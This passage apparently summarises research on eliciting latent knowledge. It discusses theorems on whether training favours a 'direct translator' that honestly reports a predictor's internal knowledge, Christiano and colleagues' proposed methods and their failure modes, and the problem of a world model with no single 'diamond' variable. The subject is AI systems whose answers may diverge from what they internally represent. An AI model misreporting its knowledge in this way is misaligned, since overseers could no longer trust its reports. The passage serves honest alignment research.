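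The second theorem applies to training that doesn't favour any one of the systems that do equally well on the training data. Real training does favour some systems over others, and its inductive bias might favour the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues expected that this could happen naturally, since the predictor already represents what is going on. They also describe several ways to encourage it, but find a possible failure for each. Researchers could instead try giving feedback on a network's internal activity, which the theorem doesn't rule out. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. A learned world model might have no single variable for "the diamond", in which case it would be unclear what an honest answer about the diamond should be.
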